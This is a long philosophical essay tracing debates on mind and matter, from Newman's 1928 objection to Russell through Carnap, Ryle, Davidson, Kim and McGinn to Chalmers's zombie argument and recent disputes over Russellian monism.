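In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman found a worse problem with Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. If Russell was right, we know that some relation among outside events has a certain pattern, but not which relation it is. Newman pointed out that this is hardly knowledge at all.

Suppose a physicist discovers that four unseen events form a chain. There is some relation that runs from the first to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third to the fourth, and holds nowhere else. Now take any four things, such as the Moon, Ana's left shoe, the Eiffel Tower and a teaspoon. In logic, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, so we can make one by listing them:

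- the Moon, then the shoe
- the shoe, then the Eiffel Tower
- the Eiffel Tower, then the teaspoon

This relation has the pattern that the physicist discovered. Any four things give sixteen ordered pairs (counting each thing paired with itself), and so 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible relations, of which twenty-four are chains of this kind. So if the physicist says only that there is a relation with this pattern, the claim is true of any world that contains at least four things. The same holds for more complicated patterns, except that they need more things, so all we could ever discover about the physical world in this way is how many things are in it.

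Newman anticipated the reply that the physicist means a real relation, such as one event causing another, and not an arbitrary list. To call a relation real or causal is to describe more than its pattern, and Russell had claimed that we know only the pattern.

Russell wrote to him that April, having read the article with "some dismay". He admitted that his statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial", and said he was ashamed not to have noticed this himself. He said he hadn't really meant what he wrote. He had always assumed that events we perceive can overlap in space and time with events we don't, and he took overlapping to be a relation we perceive. If Ana hears the clock while she sees the table, for example, she is aware of two events overlapping. Russell thought we could move from one event to another overlapping it, and eventually get from our own experience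 to the far end of the universe.

This answers Newman, since the physicist can now say which relation holds among the unseen events. But it requires us to know that the overlapping we find in experience is the same relation as the one that holds among the unseen events. Kant would have denied that we can know this, because he thought space and time belong only to how things appear to us.

The objection does not refute the weaker claim that physicists can describe how things are arranged and affect one another without saying what those things are like in themselves. Later philosophers needed only this claim to suggest that the hidden nature of matter might account for consciousness, a view they named after Russell.

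### Neutral monism now

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on neutral monism said the doctrine lived on "only as an obscure encyclopedia entry". The current version says it is becoming a live option again. The doctrine's newer defenders mostly try to avoid Mach's and James's trouble with sensations, but each proposal makes some other difficulty worse.

Kenneth Sayre proposed in 1976 that the neutral basis is information, in the mathematical sense. This doesn't seem to be a sensation, but it is hard to see how anything so abstract could make up something as solid as a stone. Sam Coleman suggests that the smallest particles have qualities such as redness that nobody is aware of. This is close to what Mach and Russell said about red patches, and Chalmers's objection about awareness applies to it directly. Erik Banks thinks that the same natural powers appear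 as a sensation of blue in a large group of nerve cells and as firing in a single cell. He calls this "a kind of physicalism", and it isn't clear what remains neutral about it.

In 2012, Thomas Nagel thought the evidence favoured some form of neutral monism over the three classic views. But he also wrote that the elements of the world are both physical and mental, which is nearer to panpsychism. He had earlier distinguished the two views sharply, calling panpsychism "dualism all the way down". In *Physics with Neutral Monism*, the physicist W. M. Stuckey and the philosopher Michael Silberstein hope to use their version of neutral monism to solve several problems in physics, and say that it gives a "far more intuitive and commonsense" account of how experience fits with physics.

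Schon (2023), in *Neutral Monism Beyond Russell*, raises a dilemma for reducing experience to something neutral. If experience can't be reduced to anything else, the project fails. If it can, there seems to be no reason to choose something neutral over the physical, which would make us materialists. Schon therefore abandons reduction and defends a version of neutral monism that relies on the idea that some properties are conventional. Russell had an answer to the second half of the dilemma. If physicists describe only how things are related, then reducing experience to the physical leaves open what the physical things are, and they might be neutral. But he would still have to answer the first half by showing how items that aren't experiences add up to Ana's seeing the table.

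## Rejecting the question, and one event under two descriptions, 1928 to 1989

In 1928, while Russell was still working out how much we can know about the hidden nature of matter, the German philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued that the larger dispute between realists and idealists was empty. Realists hold that the world exists apart from our experience, and idealists deny it. Carnap thought that neither claim was true or false. He belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted philosophy to be as exact as physics.

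### Carnap's mountain

Carnap's book *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* begins its argument with *The Meaning Criterion*. In his main example, two geographers, a realist and an idealist, go to Africa to find out whether a certain mountain exists or is only a legend. They will agree on the answer and, if there is a mountain, on its position, shape and height. They disagree only when they go beyond geography, and the realist says that the mountain is also real while the idealist says that only their perceptions of it are. Carnap mentions a further view, that something real but unknowable lies behind the mountain, which is roughly what Kant thought. No one holding these views proposes a measurement that could show the others to be wrong.

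Carnap concluded that they aren't disagreeing about anything. On his test, a statement has "factual content" only if we can conceive of an experience that would support it or its denial. "There is a three-legged table in the next room" passes because someone can go and look. "There is a shade of red that terrifies whoever sees it" also passes because we can imagine seeing one, even though nobody knows how to find it. "Jupiter is sitting in this cloud" fails if the speaker adds that the cloud would look and sound exactly the same without him. Carnap thought such a sentence was as meaningless as "this triangle is virtuous" and, in the end, as "bu ba bi".

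He applied the same test to other people's minds. Suppose a neighbour sees the walker stub a toe and says that it hurt. Carnap held that this statement has the same theoretical content as one about the walker's wincing and cries, and about how she would react if somebody touched the toe. The neighbour also imagines a feeling, but Carnap thought this only accompanies the statement, as a tone of voice might, and adds nothing that could be true or false. On his view, then, neither the claim that the walker feels something behind the wincing nor its denial has any theoretical content.

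The test doesn't seem to pass itself, since it is hard to conceive of an experience that would support it. In 1936 Carnap began to present it as a proposal about what language scientists should use, but as Friedl (2021) remarks in *Realism and Anti-Realism in Young Carnap*, a metaphysician has little to fear from a proposal. Carl Hempel, who shared many of Carnap's aims, showed in 1950 that tests of this kind count some nonsense as meaningful. If we look in the next room and find no table, we have evidence against the whole sentence "There is a table in the next room and the Absolute is perfect," so by the test it has factual content. Carnap could require each half to pass alone, but W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that scientific statements can hardly ever be tested alone. Physicists can predict a reading from a claim about electrons only by adding claims about the instrument, so a rule strict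 enough to exclude claims about the Absolute may also exclude claims about electrons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap's influence declined when his movement lost its dominance in the 1950s and 1960s.

Friedl thinks Carnap had an older argument that doesn't need the test. A word means something only if it marks a difference within our system of concepts. "Real" does this when a historian asks whether the Trojan War was real or a legend. Someone who says that everything we could ever study is real, or that none of it is, uses the word where it marks no difference.

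This is harder to dismiss, but Friedl argues that it doesn't leave Carnap neutral. If the real things are those that fit into science, we need to know which science, since a novelist could invent a complete science. Carnap answered that it is the one the scientists of our culture accept. But the novelist's science could include the sentence "the scientists of our culture accept this science". If Carnap replies that they *really* accept ours, he is talking like the realist. And if "real" just means whatever scientists accept as real, then reality changes when they change their minds, which is close to idealism.

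### Ryle's category mistake

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, tried in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) to get rid of the problem by looking at how we talk about minds. In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, then asks where the University is. The visitor expects another building, but the University is just the way these places work together. Ryle called the visitor's error a category mistake. He thought Descartes had made one too, by supposing that the mind is a further thing behind everything people do and say. Ryle called this the dogma of the ghost in the machine. He accepted that there are minds and that there are bodies, but thought it was a sort of joke to put them on one list, as if someone announced that the tide, people's hopes and the average age of death were all rising.

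Ryle's best argument concerns skill. If acting intelligently required first thinking out what to do, that thinking could itself be done well or stupidly, so it would need earlier thinking to guide it, and nobody could ever get started. Ryle concluded that a good chess player does one thing, which is to play in a certain way. On his view, when we say that somebody is clever or wants tea, we are describing how they tend to behave, just as we call a glass brittle because it would shatter if we hit it.

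This argument works well against one picture of skill, but it doesn't extend to pain. A walker with a throbbing toe may sit still and say nothing, and what she feels then doesn't seem to be a tendency to do anything. The Oxford example also assumes what Ryle needed to prove. Visitors who learn how the colleges work together can see that there is nothing more to look for, but someone who knew everything the walker does and would do could still sensibly ask what she feels. Ryle's tendencies also seem to need explaining, just as we expect a glass's structure to explain why it is brittle. Materialists in the 1950s looked for such an explanation and thought they had found it in the brain.

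### Strawson on persons

In *Individuals* (1959), P. F. Strawson argued that Descartes had started in the wrong place, because the concept of a person is primitive, so we can't build it out of the concepts of a mind and a body. On his view, a person is a single thing with both physical properties, such as weighing seventy kilos, and mental ones, such as feeling pain in a toe.

His argument starts from what it takes to think "I am in pain". The walker can think of a pain as *hers* only if she has some idea of what it would be for a pain to be somebody else's, so she must be able to pick out other subjects of experience. She couldn't do this if they were pure minds, because she would have no way to find one or to tell it from another. She must therefore be able to recognise which of the things she sees and touches also feel. If so, nobody can begin with their own mind and then wonder whether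 there are others.

Strawson's view is about as close to common sense as a view can get, but his argument concerns the concepts we have to use and leaves open what persons are made of. People identified water as a single substance long before chemists discovered its composition, and a materialist can say that the same has happened with persons. Strawson also doesn't explain how the pain makes the leg move, even if both belong to one thing. Schwitzgebel observes that in a 1985 book, Strawson still could not find a satisfactory commonsense account of this.

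### Davidson's argument

The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), offered an account of how thoughts move bodies. He started from three claims:

- Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones.
- If one event causes another, a strict law covers them, meaning a law with no exceptions.
- There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

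These claims seem to conflict. If the walker takes off her shoe because she wants to look at her toe, and every cause falls under a strict law, then a strict law ought to connect wishes like hers with movements like hers.

Davidson answered that laws apply to events only under certain descriptions, whereas events cause one another however we describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives the example of a bomb that brings down a bridge. If the explosion was the day's most newsworthy event, then the day's most newsworthy event brought down the bridge. But the relevant laws concern things like pressure and steel, not newsworthiness.

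Likewise, the wish caused a movement, so a strict law covers the two. That law can't be about wishes, because no strict law is. Davidson thought only physics held out the promise of a complete system of strict laws, so the law must be physical, and the wish must have a physical description. He held that any event with a physical description is a physical event. He called the theory anomalous monism, "anomalous" because mental events, described as mental, fall under no strict law.

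Earlier identity theorists assumed they needed to find laws connecting kinds of mental state with kinds of brain state, such as pain with the firing of C-fibres. Davidson argued from the absence of such laws that each mental event is a physical event, and his argument doesn't require anyone to know which one. In the late 1990s he added that strict laws would describe large regions of space, so the physical description of a wish may not pick out a neat event in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points out how little having a physical description might amount to, since "It occurs in the Milky Way" is also a physical description of a thought.

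Davidson's argument depends on the claim that there are no strict laws of the mental. He holds this because we can find out what people believe and want only by making sense of them as a whole. Suppose we define believing that there is life on Mars as saying "yes" when asked whether there is. This works only if the person understands English, notices the question and means to answer it, and every attempt to fix the definition adds another mental condition. We also can't say that people have a belief unless it fits tolerably well with the rest of what they think and do. Davidson compares this with measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third, or the concept of length makes no sense. In the same way, he thinks, having beliefs requires rough consistency. Physicists can describe a brain without finding it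 reasonable, so he concludes that mental and physical descriptions will never match exactly.

Davidson admitted that this isn't a proof. The argument also seems to apply only to states such as beliefs and wishes, which have to make sense together. Davidson thought that his definition of a mental event included pains, but the encyclopedia article takes his theory not to address them, because a pain doesn't have to be consistent with anything. The definition even includes a collision between two distant stars, if it happens just as Jones notices a pencil rolling, because we can describe it as the collision that happened when Jones noticed the pencil. Davidson didn't mind this. Nancy Cartwright has rejected the claim that strict laws cover every cause, which Davidson at first assumed.

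### Freedom and physics

Davidson opened and closed his paper with passages from Kant, who had wanted human actions to be both free and part of nature. Anomalous monism seems to allow this without requiring a choice made outside time. Physicists could in principle bring each of these events under their laws. Yet someone who knew the entire physical history of the world couldn't use it to predict or explain a single decision, described as a decision. To understand why the walker took off her shoe, we have to know what she wanted and what she expected to see.

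Davidson claimed only that this lawlessness is necessary for freedom, and it is far from sufficient. If earlier events and strict laws determine how her hand moves, they do so however we describe the movement, so someone who worries about that will find little reassurance in the fact that the laws don't use words like "decide".

Spinoza is an obvious precursor of the theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* notes that Davidson acknowledged this. But for Spinoza one thing causes another only under an attribute, so the mind never moves the body. Davidson held almost the opposite, that events cause other events however we describe them, so he could say, as common sense does, that the walker's wish moved her hand.

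### Kim's objection and Davidson's reply

Jaegwon Kim, a Korean-American philosopher, argued in *The myth of non-reductive materialism* (1989) that this makes the mental irrelevant. On Davidson's account the wish did move the hand, but it falls under a strict law because of its physical properties. Those are already sufficient for the movement, so the fact that the event was a wish to see a toe seems to contribute nothing. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano's high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. Critics say that Davidson lets mental events cause things only in the way that meaningful sounds break glass.

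Davidson replied in 1993 that the objection is confused. In his view, only events cause things, so it makes no sense to ask which of an event's properties did the causing. This is consistent but unsatisfying, because in the soprano example we understand what someone means by saying that the pitch mattered and the words didn't.

Davidson had a better reply. He had held since 1970 that mental properties depend on physical ones, so that two events can't be physically alike but mentally different. If the event in the walker had not been a wish to see her toe, it would therefore have differed physically too, and might not have moved her hand. In this sense mental properties make a difference to what happens, but so does the needle of a speedometer. If the needle had pointed to twenty instead of sixty, the car would have been going more slowly and would have stopped before the wall, yet the needle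 didn't cause the crash. The dependence is also hard to reconcile with Davidson's denial of strict laws linking the mental and the physical, since it seems to imply that any event physically exactly like this one must be a wish to see a toe. He said that the connections hold only other things being equal, but didn't work this out.

Davidson also pointed to our interests when we ask why someone acted. If we ask a woman why she raised her hand and she describes her brain activity and muscle contractions, she hasn't answered us. We wanted to hear that she was greeting a friend. This is a good reason to go on explaining people's actions by what they want. Kim could agree, because it concerns what we find illuminating, and he was asking what caused the hand to move.

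### McGinn's hidden answer

The British philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) that some natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness, but that humans will never understand how, because our minds can't form a concept of that property. No species can perceive everything (bees see ultraviolet light and we don't), and McGinn saw no reason to think our ability to form concepts is unlimited. He borrowed a distinction from the linguist Noam Chomsky between problems, which human minds can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they can't.

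McGinn thinks this one is a mystery because we have two ways of approaching the property and neither lets us grasp it. By attending to our own experience we learn what pain is like, but nothing about how a brain produces it. By studying brains we learn about things laid out in space, and scientists who posit something unseen to explain what they observe in a brain never need to mention consciousness. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that this is an intuition and hardly an argument, and that it fits badly with intellectual history. Physicists now have concepts, such as curved spacetime, that nobody could have got by looking. McGinn can reply that they needed these to explain what people had observed. In *Mysterian News* in May 2026, McGinn recalled expecting that colleagues would think him eccentric and that the thesis would be mainstream after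 five years, and wrote that he had been right.

People find it much easier to accept that we can't know the answer than that there is nothing to know. For example, there was some exact number of blades of grass in the walker's garden on the day she stubbed her toe, though nobody will ever know it. On McGinn's view, her pain and the stone are both real, and the pain can make her hop. Like Elisabeth of Bohemia, she knows *that* the mind moves the body but not *how*. Schwitzgebel likewise thinks that agnosticism about whether we have souls is probably compatible with common sense.

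McGinn goes beyond agnosticism, though, because he is sure that the answer is natural, and people who believe in souls won't agree. He also avoids conflict with common sense partly by not saying what property explains consciousness. If we could grasp it, we might discover that thermostats have it too.

### Is it bizarre to reject the question?

Schwitzgebel counts views that reject the question as bizarre, like all the others. He doesn't mind materialists who say that dualists talk gibberish about souls. A thorough rejection goes further, because if "there are souls" means nothing, then "there are no souls" means nothing either. A materialist who believes that no part of us outlives the body couldn't meaningfully say so. Carnap accepted the equivalent point about his geographers, writing that their claims were not false, because they had no meaning.

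The denial of nonsense may not always be nonsense. Carnap put "this rock is sad" on his list of meaningless expressions, but most people would say that a rock is *not* sad, and think that this is true. Ryle's visitor learns something when a guide explains that the University isn't another building. Perhaps, then, the materialist can truly say that there is no ghost in the machine. But a philosopher who escapes Schwitzgebel's charge in this way no longer rejects the question whether we have souls, because the question then has an answer, and the dualist has got it wrong. Ryle did in fact call Descartes's doctrine false.

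A narrower rejection works better. Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, remarked in 1936 that anyone can test the hypothesis of immortality by waiting until they die. Carnap's test allows this, since we can conceive of having experiences after our funeral. So Carnap could let the materialist deny the life after death that most believers in souls hope for. He would have to call the question empty only for a soul that makes no difference to any possible experience, and it isn't clear that most people have a confident opinion about souls like that. If they don't, the narrower rejection isn't bizarre by Schwitzgebel's definition.

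But Carnap also thought there was no fact about whether the walker feels anything beyond what her behaviour would reveal, or whether the stone exists apart from anyone's experience. Most people are as sure of her pain as they are of anything about another person, and when they call it pain they mean more than her wincing. This part of Carnap's view is bizarre, whatever we decide about souls.

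## Property dualism and Russellian monism since 1996

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers started from the conviction, opposite to Carnap's, that the walker's pain is a further fact about her. He concluded that materialism is false and defended a form of property dualism, in which experience is a basic feature of the world alongside the physical ones.

Chalmers's own theory also proved hard to believe. Over the next twenty years he and others worked out a compromise between it and materialism. They call it Russellian monism because it accounts for consciousness by the inner nature of matter, which Russell thought physicists leave out.

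### Zombies

In films, zombies are corpses that walk. In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical copy of a conscious being that has no experiences at all. When the walker's zombie twin stubs a toe, the same signals travel up the same nerves, and the twin yelps, hops and complains about the stone, but feels nothing. Chalmers doesn't believe that there are any zombies. His argument needs only the claim that there could have been. A later paper by Chalmers (2013), *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, sets it out roughly like this:

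1. We can conceive of a world that is physically exactly like ours but in which nobody is conscious.
2. If we can conceive of such a world, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, materialism is false.
4. So materialism is false.

In this argument, we can conceive of something if we find that reasoning alone doesn't rule it out. We can conceive of a unicycle a mile high, though nobody will ever build one, but not of a square circle. Chalmers thinks zombies are conceivable, like the unicycle. To see why step 3 is plausible, we can imagine God making the world. If materialism is true, God had nothing left to do after making the particles and setting them in motion, because our pains came with them, just as enough people standing together make a crowd. If a zombie world is possible, God had to do something more to give us feelings.

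Some materialists reject step 1. They say that anyone who fully understood what pain does in the walker, such as getting her attention and making her protect the toe, would see that a twin in whom all this happened would be in pain. Chalmers replies that most philosophers find this too deflating to believe.

Other materialists accept step 1 and reject step 2. People could once conceive of water without hydrogen, but water is H₂O, so water without hydrogen is impossible. The American philosopher Saul Kripke had already explained why this comparison doesn't help with pain. Those people were really conceiving of some other liquid that looks and tastes like water, which is possible. But anything that feels exactly like pain *is* pain. So these materialists have to believe in a connection between brains and feelings that holds in every possible world and that no amount of reasoning would reveal.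 Chalmers thinks we know of no other connection like that.

A materialist can answer that we should expect one odd case here, because our own brain states are the only things we know both by studying them and by being in them. This is reasonable, so the zombie argument falls short of a proof. But the materialist is still asking us to accept the connection without understanding it.

### Basic laws and a thermostat

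Chalmers thought zombies were possible in the sense that God could have made them, but that they could not exist in our world. He thought our world has basic laws that link experiences with physical events, in addition to the laws of physics. Similarly, when nineteenth-century physicists failed to explain electricity and magnetism mechanically, they accepted electric charge as basic and looked for the laws that govern it.

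Chalmers proposed a law that two systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. To argue for it, he imagined someone replacing a person's brain cells, one at a time, with chips that pass on exactly the same signals. If the walker went through this while her toe was throbbing, she would go on saying that it hurt badly, because the signals to her tongue would be the same. If her pain faded as the chips went in, at some stage she would have only a faint ache but sincerely insist that it was agony, although nothing was wrong with her reasoning. Chalmers found this very hard to believe, and concluded that the pain would stay.

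Chalmers was more tentative about a law linking experience with information. A thermostat has three states, since the room can be too cold, too hot or about right. If information always comes with experience, a thermostat might have three very simple experiences, which he compared to seeing nothing but black, white or grey. He didn't think it would have thoughts or a sense of itself. The American philosopher John Searle called the view "breathtakingly implausible", and most people would surely agree.

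### Why the walker says that it hurts

Chalmers's theory also makes it hard to see what experiences do. If physical events already have sufficient physical causes, and basic laws merely add feelings to some of them, the feelings have nothing left to cause. Chalmers didn't insist on this conclusion, known as epiphenomenalism. A dualist can suppose that physics leaves gaps for consciousness to fill, perhaps in quantum mechanics, though Chalmers later described this as a large bet on the future of physics. The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley had accepted epiphenomenalism, comparing mental events to a steam whistle that contributes nothing to the locomotive's work (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epiphenomenalism*, 1999).

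The strangest consequence of epiphenomenalism is that our experiences do not cause what we say about them. When the walker says "my toe hurts", a series of physical causes runs from her toe through her brain to her tongue, and on this view the pain is not one of them. Her zombie twin says the same words for the same physical reasons. Chalmers's zombie twin also writes *The Conscious Mind*, and is wrong whenever he claims to be conscious.

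If the walker's pain has no effect on her beliefs, how does she know that she is in pain? Philosophers call this the self-stultification objection, because epiphenomenalists seem unable to know about the experiences their theory describes. In *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*, Strøm-Hansen (2021) defends a reply by William Robinson, one of the few philosophers who accept epiphenomenalism. On this reply, one effect is often good evidence of another effect of the same cause. An electrical discharge causes both the flash of lightning and the thunder, so anyone who hears thunder can be fairly sure there was a flash, even though the flash didn't cause the thunder. In the same way, a single brain event might cause both the pain and the belief that it hurts.

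This explains why such beliefs are usually true, but the walker doesn't infer her pain from something that usually accompanies it. Chalmers said in 1996 that she knows about her pain simply by having it, and that her twin lacks this evidence. That seems right, but it is still a remarkable coincidence that her words match her feelings, and Chalmers came to count such coincidences against epiphenomenalism. William James had noticed another coincidence, that burns and wounds hurt while food and rest are pleasant. Natural selection could explain this if pain made animals avoid things, but if pains and pleasures do nothing, burns could just as well have been pleasant and food painful.

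Schwitzgebel (2014), in *My Reaction to David Chalmers's The Conscious Mind, 18 Years Later*, names Chalmers's book as the one that changed his mind. He didn't accept its conclusions, but it convinced him that anyone who avoids its strange results has to say something that seems at least as strange.

### Two arguments and a synthesis

In 2013 Chalmers gave equal weight to an argument on the other side:

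1. Experiences make a difference to physical events. The walker's pain, for instance, is one of the reasons why her leg moves.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a complete physical explanation.
3. If so, nothing makes a difference to physical events unless it is itself physical or consists of what is physical.
4. So experiences are physical or consist of what is physical, and materialism is true.

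Step 3 allows for ordinary causes. A complete explanation of how one billiard ball moves another need mention only their particles, but the first ball is still a cause because it consists of those particles. An experience that basic laws add to the brain doesn't consist of particles, so it would compete with the physical cause.

Chalmers found both this causal argument and the zombie argument strong, but they have opposite conclusions. He therefore proposed what he called a Hegelian argument, with materialism as the thesis, dualism as the antithesis and panpsychism as the synthesis. The synthesis depends on two meanings of "physical". In the narrow sense, physical properties are the ones physicists describe, such as an electron's tendency to repel other electrons. In the broad sense, they also include the inner nature that makes the electron repel them. Chalmers supposes that this inner nature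 is an experience, far simpler than seeing red, and that a great many such experiences in the walker's brain together make up her pain.

When we conceive of the zombie twin of a woman in pain, we hold fixed everything that physicists and physiologists could tell us about her, but not the inner nature of her particles, because we have no idea what it is. So we have conceived of a twin who has the same structure and feels nothing, but not of one who also has the same inner natures. If those inner natures make up her pain, a twin who shared them would be in pain too. The zombie argument therefore shows at most that pain is not physical in the narrow sense.

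The causal argument needs a similar correction. On Chalmers's proposal, the electron's experience is what does the repelling, so it is not an addition to the physical cause. The walker's pain consists of many such experiences and shares in their effects, as a billiard ball shares in the effects of its particles. Her leg moves exactly as physicists would predict, without a soul having to interfere. Every physical event has a complete physical explanation as long as "physical" includes inner natures. So the causal argument shows at most that pain is physical in this broad sense, which is compatible with what the zombie argument shows.

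Chalmers thinks it is only a verbal question whether to call the result materialism. It isn't materialism if matter, by definition, must not be intrinsically mental. It may still sound like the identity theory, since a Russellian monist can also say that pain is the firing of C-fibres. Goff's *Against Constitutive Russellian Monism* explains the difference. Russellian monists and identity theorists agree that nobody could work out by reasoning alone that pain is the firing of C-fibres. Russellian monists think this is because neuroscientists describe the firing only "from the outside", by what it does, and that someone who grasped its whole nature would see that it was pain. Many materialists think that even this person wouldn't see it.

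The synthesis agrees with common sense that pain moves the leg and that the stone was there all along. It departs from common sense about which things have minds, though less than the word "panpsychism" suggests. For Chalmers, it is enough for panpsychism that some basic kind of particle has experiences, and the Eiffel Tower and the city of Canberra need not have any. The stone in the grass could then be made of particles that feel, yet feel nothing itself. Nagasawa (2021), in *A Panpsychist Dead End*, likewise describes panpsychism as disagreeing with common sense only about the smallest things. Most people would still confidently deny that an electron feels anything.

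### Does the inner nature have to be experience?

Galen Strawson, the son of P. F. Strawson, argued in 2006 that real materialists must be panpsychists. By real materialists he meant those who accept that we have experiences, which he thought was as certain as anything. Since they think everything is physical, they must think that experiences are physical too and come from whatever brains consist of.

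Like Bruentrup, Strawson allowed that things can have properties their parts lack, as long as something about the parts accounts for them. Otherwise the appearance of a new property would be, in words that Nagasawa quotes, "a miracle every time it occurs". Strawson thought nothing about wholly unfeeling parts could account for a feeling. He concluded that at least some basic ingredients of matter have experiences, and that it is simplest to suppose that all of them do.

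Strawson's claim is surprising partly because he uses "physical" for everything in nature, including the inner natures that physicists don't describe. Chalmers thinks that once this is clear, the two of them hardly disagree. Materialists who use "physical" only for what physicists describe will say that Strawson has changed the subject, but he can still reasonably ask them how a world of that kind comes to include feeling.

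His argument also has a gap. Even if something about the parts must account for the feeling, it doesn't follow that this something is itself a feeling. Chalmers calls the alternative panprotopsychism, the view that the smallest things have special properties that are not experiences but make up experiences when suitably combined. An electron would feel nothing, and neither would a stone, because its particles are not arranged in the right way. To keep ordinary materialism from counting as panprotopsychism, Chalmers adds that the special properties must go beyond structure, and that someone who knew all about them could work out by reasoning who was conscious and what their experience was like.

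This version answers the zombie argument and the causal argument in the same way as panpsychism, and is much easier to believe, since hardly anyone has a confident opinion about the hidden properties of electrons. But its defenders can say very little about what those properties are. Derk Pereboom, an American philosopher, has suggested perfect solidity, an idea that goes back to John Locke. This is a specific proposal, but it is hard to see how a great deal of solidity could add up to a pain.

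Panpsychists have a related problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* reports that they usually expect the experiences of particles to be very unlike ours, which makes the view easier to accept. But if these experiences are different enough from ours, one may doubt that they are experiences at all, and then panpsychism differs little from panprotopsychism.

### Does the inner nature do any work?

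The main attraction of Russellian monism is that it seems to let the walker's pain move her leg. Robert Howell (2014), in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*, argues that it doesn't. He uses experiences of colour as stand-ins for whatever electrons feel. Suppose that in our world things with negative charge experience red. Under different laws of nature, they might have experienced green, while things with some other property experienced red. There might even have been laws under which some negatively charged things experienced red and others green. Then a particle that experienced red and one that experienced green would repel other particles in exactly the same way. So how particles feel doesn't seem to be what makes them repel anything.

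Howell concludes that the feeling belongs to the cause but contributes nothing to the effect, just as a brick's redness doesn't help it break a window. He adds that if the small experiences contribute nothing, the walker's pain, which they make up, can contribute something only if brains have powers that their particles lack. Such powers would again conflict with causal closure. Kim made the same objection to Davidson about wishes.

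One objection to Howell is that redness might give an electron its powers even though greenness could have done so, just as Barack Obama had the powers of the US president even though Mitt Romney could have had them. Howell replies that Obama had those powers because he held the office, not because he was Obama. In 2018 William Robinson reached a conclusion like Howell's. It suited him because it would mean that Russellian monists are no better off than epiphenomenalists.

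Alter and Coleman (2019), in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, reply that Howell's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "possible". If he means that the colours could have been swapped under different laws, that possibility doesn't show what causes what under ours. Striking a match causes a flame, even if it might have caused frost under other laws. If he means that the colours could be swapped under our own laws, Russellian monists should deny this, because the laws that link redness with negative charge are among the laws of nature.

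This is a good answer to the argument from swapped colours. But Howell can still ask what it is about redness that makes whatever has it repel things. If the answer is "nothing, it's just a law", he can ask why we needed redness. Russellian monists believe in inner natures because they think something about an electron must account for its tendency to repel. If redness can have its effects with nothing to account for them, perhaps the electron can have its tendency that way too.

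The reply also fails to preserve everything the walker believes. She thinks she lifts her foot because the pain is unpleasant. But if the laws could just as easily have linked the injury to a pleasant feeling, and she would still have lifted her foot, then it is only luck that injuries hurt. James argued that epiphenomenalism implies the same coincidence.

A Russellian monist can avoid all this by holding that feelings have their effects by their nature. Chalmers credits a version of this view to Mørch, who thinks we cannot really conceive of a pain that doesn't incline anyone to avoid it. If so, nothing pleasant could have taken the place of the walker's pain. This view is much closer to what people ordinarily believe, and Howell agrees that it may escape his argument.

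He thinks it has too serious a drawback, though. Descartes and many others have found it conceivable that minds could exist without bodies. A Russellian monist who says that experience can't exist without its physical effects must explain why such minds are impossible even though they are conceivable, and a materialist can then say the same about zombies. Alter and Coleman think Howell has misunderstood what Russellian monists are committed to. One could also say that pain necessarily makes its owner *try* to escape, which even a bodiless mind might do. But this is easier to accept for pain than for any feelings electrons might have, because nobody can say why a feeling should make its owner repel other electrons.

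### The disenchanted dualist and the disenchanted materialist

In *Pessimism about Russellian Monism*, Amy Kind thinks the view leaves the old dispute where it was, though she doesn't argue that it is false. Chalmers had already suggested in 1996 that the physical and the experiential might turn out to be two aspects of one thing, as matter and energy did. Since then philosophers have proposed four kinds of inner nature of matter: experience, the raw material of experience, something neutral, or something physical of a special sort. Kind argues that the last three hardly differ, because what matters about each is that it isn't experience, so only two positions remain, that the inner nature is experience and that it isn't.

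She illustrates this with two stories. A dualist is sure that consciousness is basic but can't explain how it makes anything happen. A materialist is sure that it isn't basic but can't answer the zombie argument. The ghost of "Russell past" visits each of them, and both become Russellian monists. Although they seem to have reached a compromise, they still disagree about whether consciousness is basic, because the former dualist thinks the inner nature of matter is experience and the former materialist thinks it isn't.

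Kind is right that the disagreement between dualists and materialists survives. But if Russellian monism works, it solves a problem for each side. Dualists no longer have to choose between epiphenomenalism and gaps in physics, and materialists no longer have to deny that zombies are conceivable. The compromise can be worth having even if the two sides go on arguing. Whether it works matters more, and Brian Cutter thinks that anyone led to it by the zombie argument is not justified in stopping there.

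### Yellow, ghosts and the middle ground

Many physical facts about the brain are still undiscovered. To be sure that zombies are conceivable, we must be sure that none of these facts would reveal that someone is conscious. In *Against the Middle Ground*, Cutter asks where this confidence comes from. The usual answer is that physical facts are all about how things are arranged and affect one another, and no such facts would reveal a feeling.

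Cutter finds it just as plausible that facts about the insides of particles wouldn't reveal an experience. Suppose we knew what it was like to be every particle in a person's brain. Whatever experiences the particles had, or whatever qualities they had that weren't experiences, it would still be conceivable that the brain as a whole felt nothing. Or suppose the person is looking at a buttercup. It seems that we could never work out that she has a sensation of yellow from facts that don't mention that sensation. Some animals that can see don't have our sensations of colour, so electrons surely don't have them either, and facts about electrons would therefore not tell us that she sees yellow. Cutter thinks that if we trust such judgements when they count against materialism, we should trust them here.

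He also reverses the zombie argument. He defines a ghost as something that has all the walker's experiences but no body and no parts. Ghosts seem conceivable, and Descartes imagined something similar when he doubted that he had a body. So if conceivable things are possible, ghosts are possible. But if pain *is* an arrangement of many particles' inner natures, nothing without parts could be in pain.

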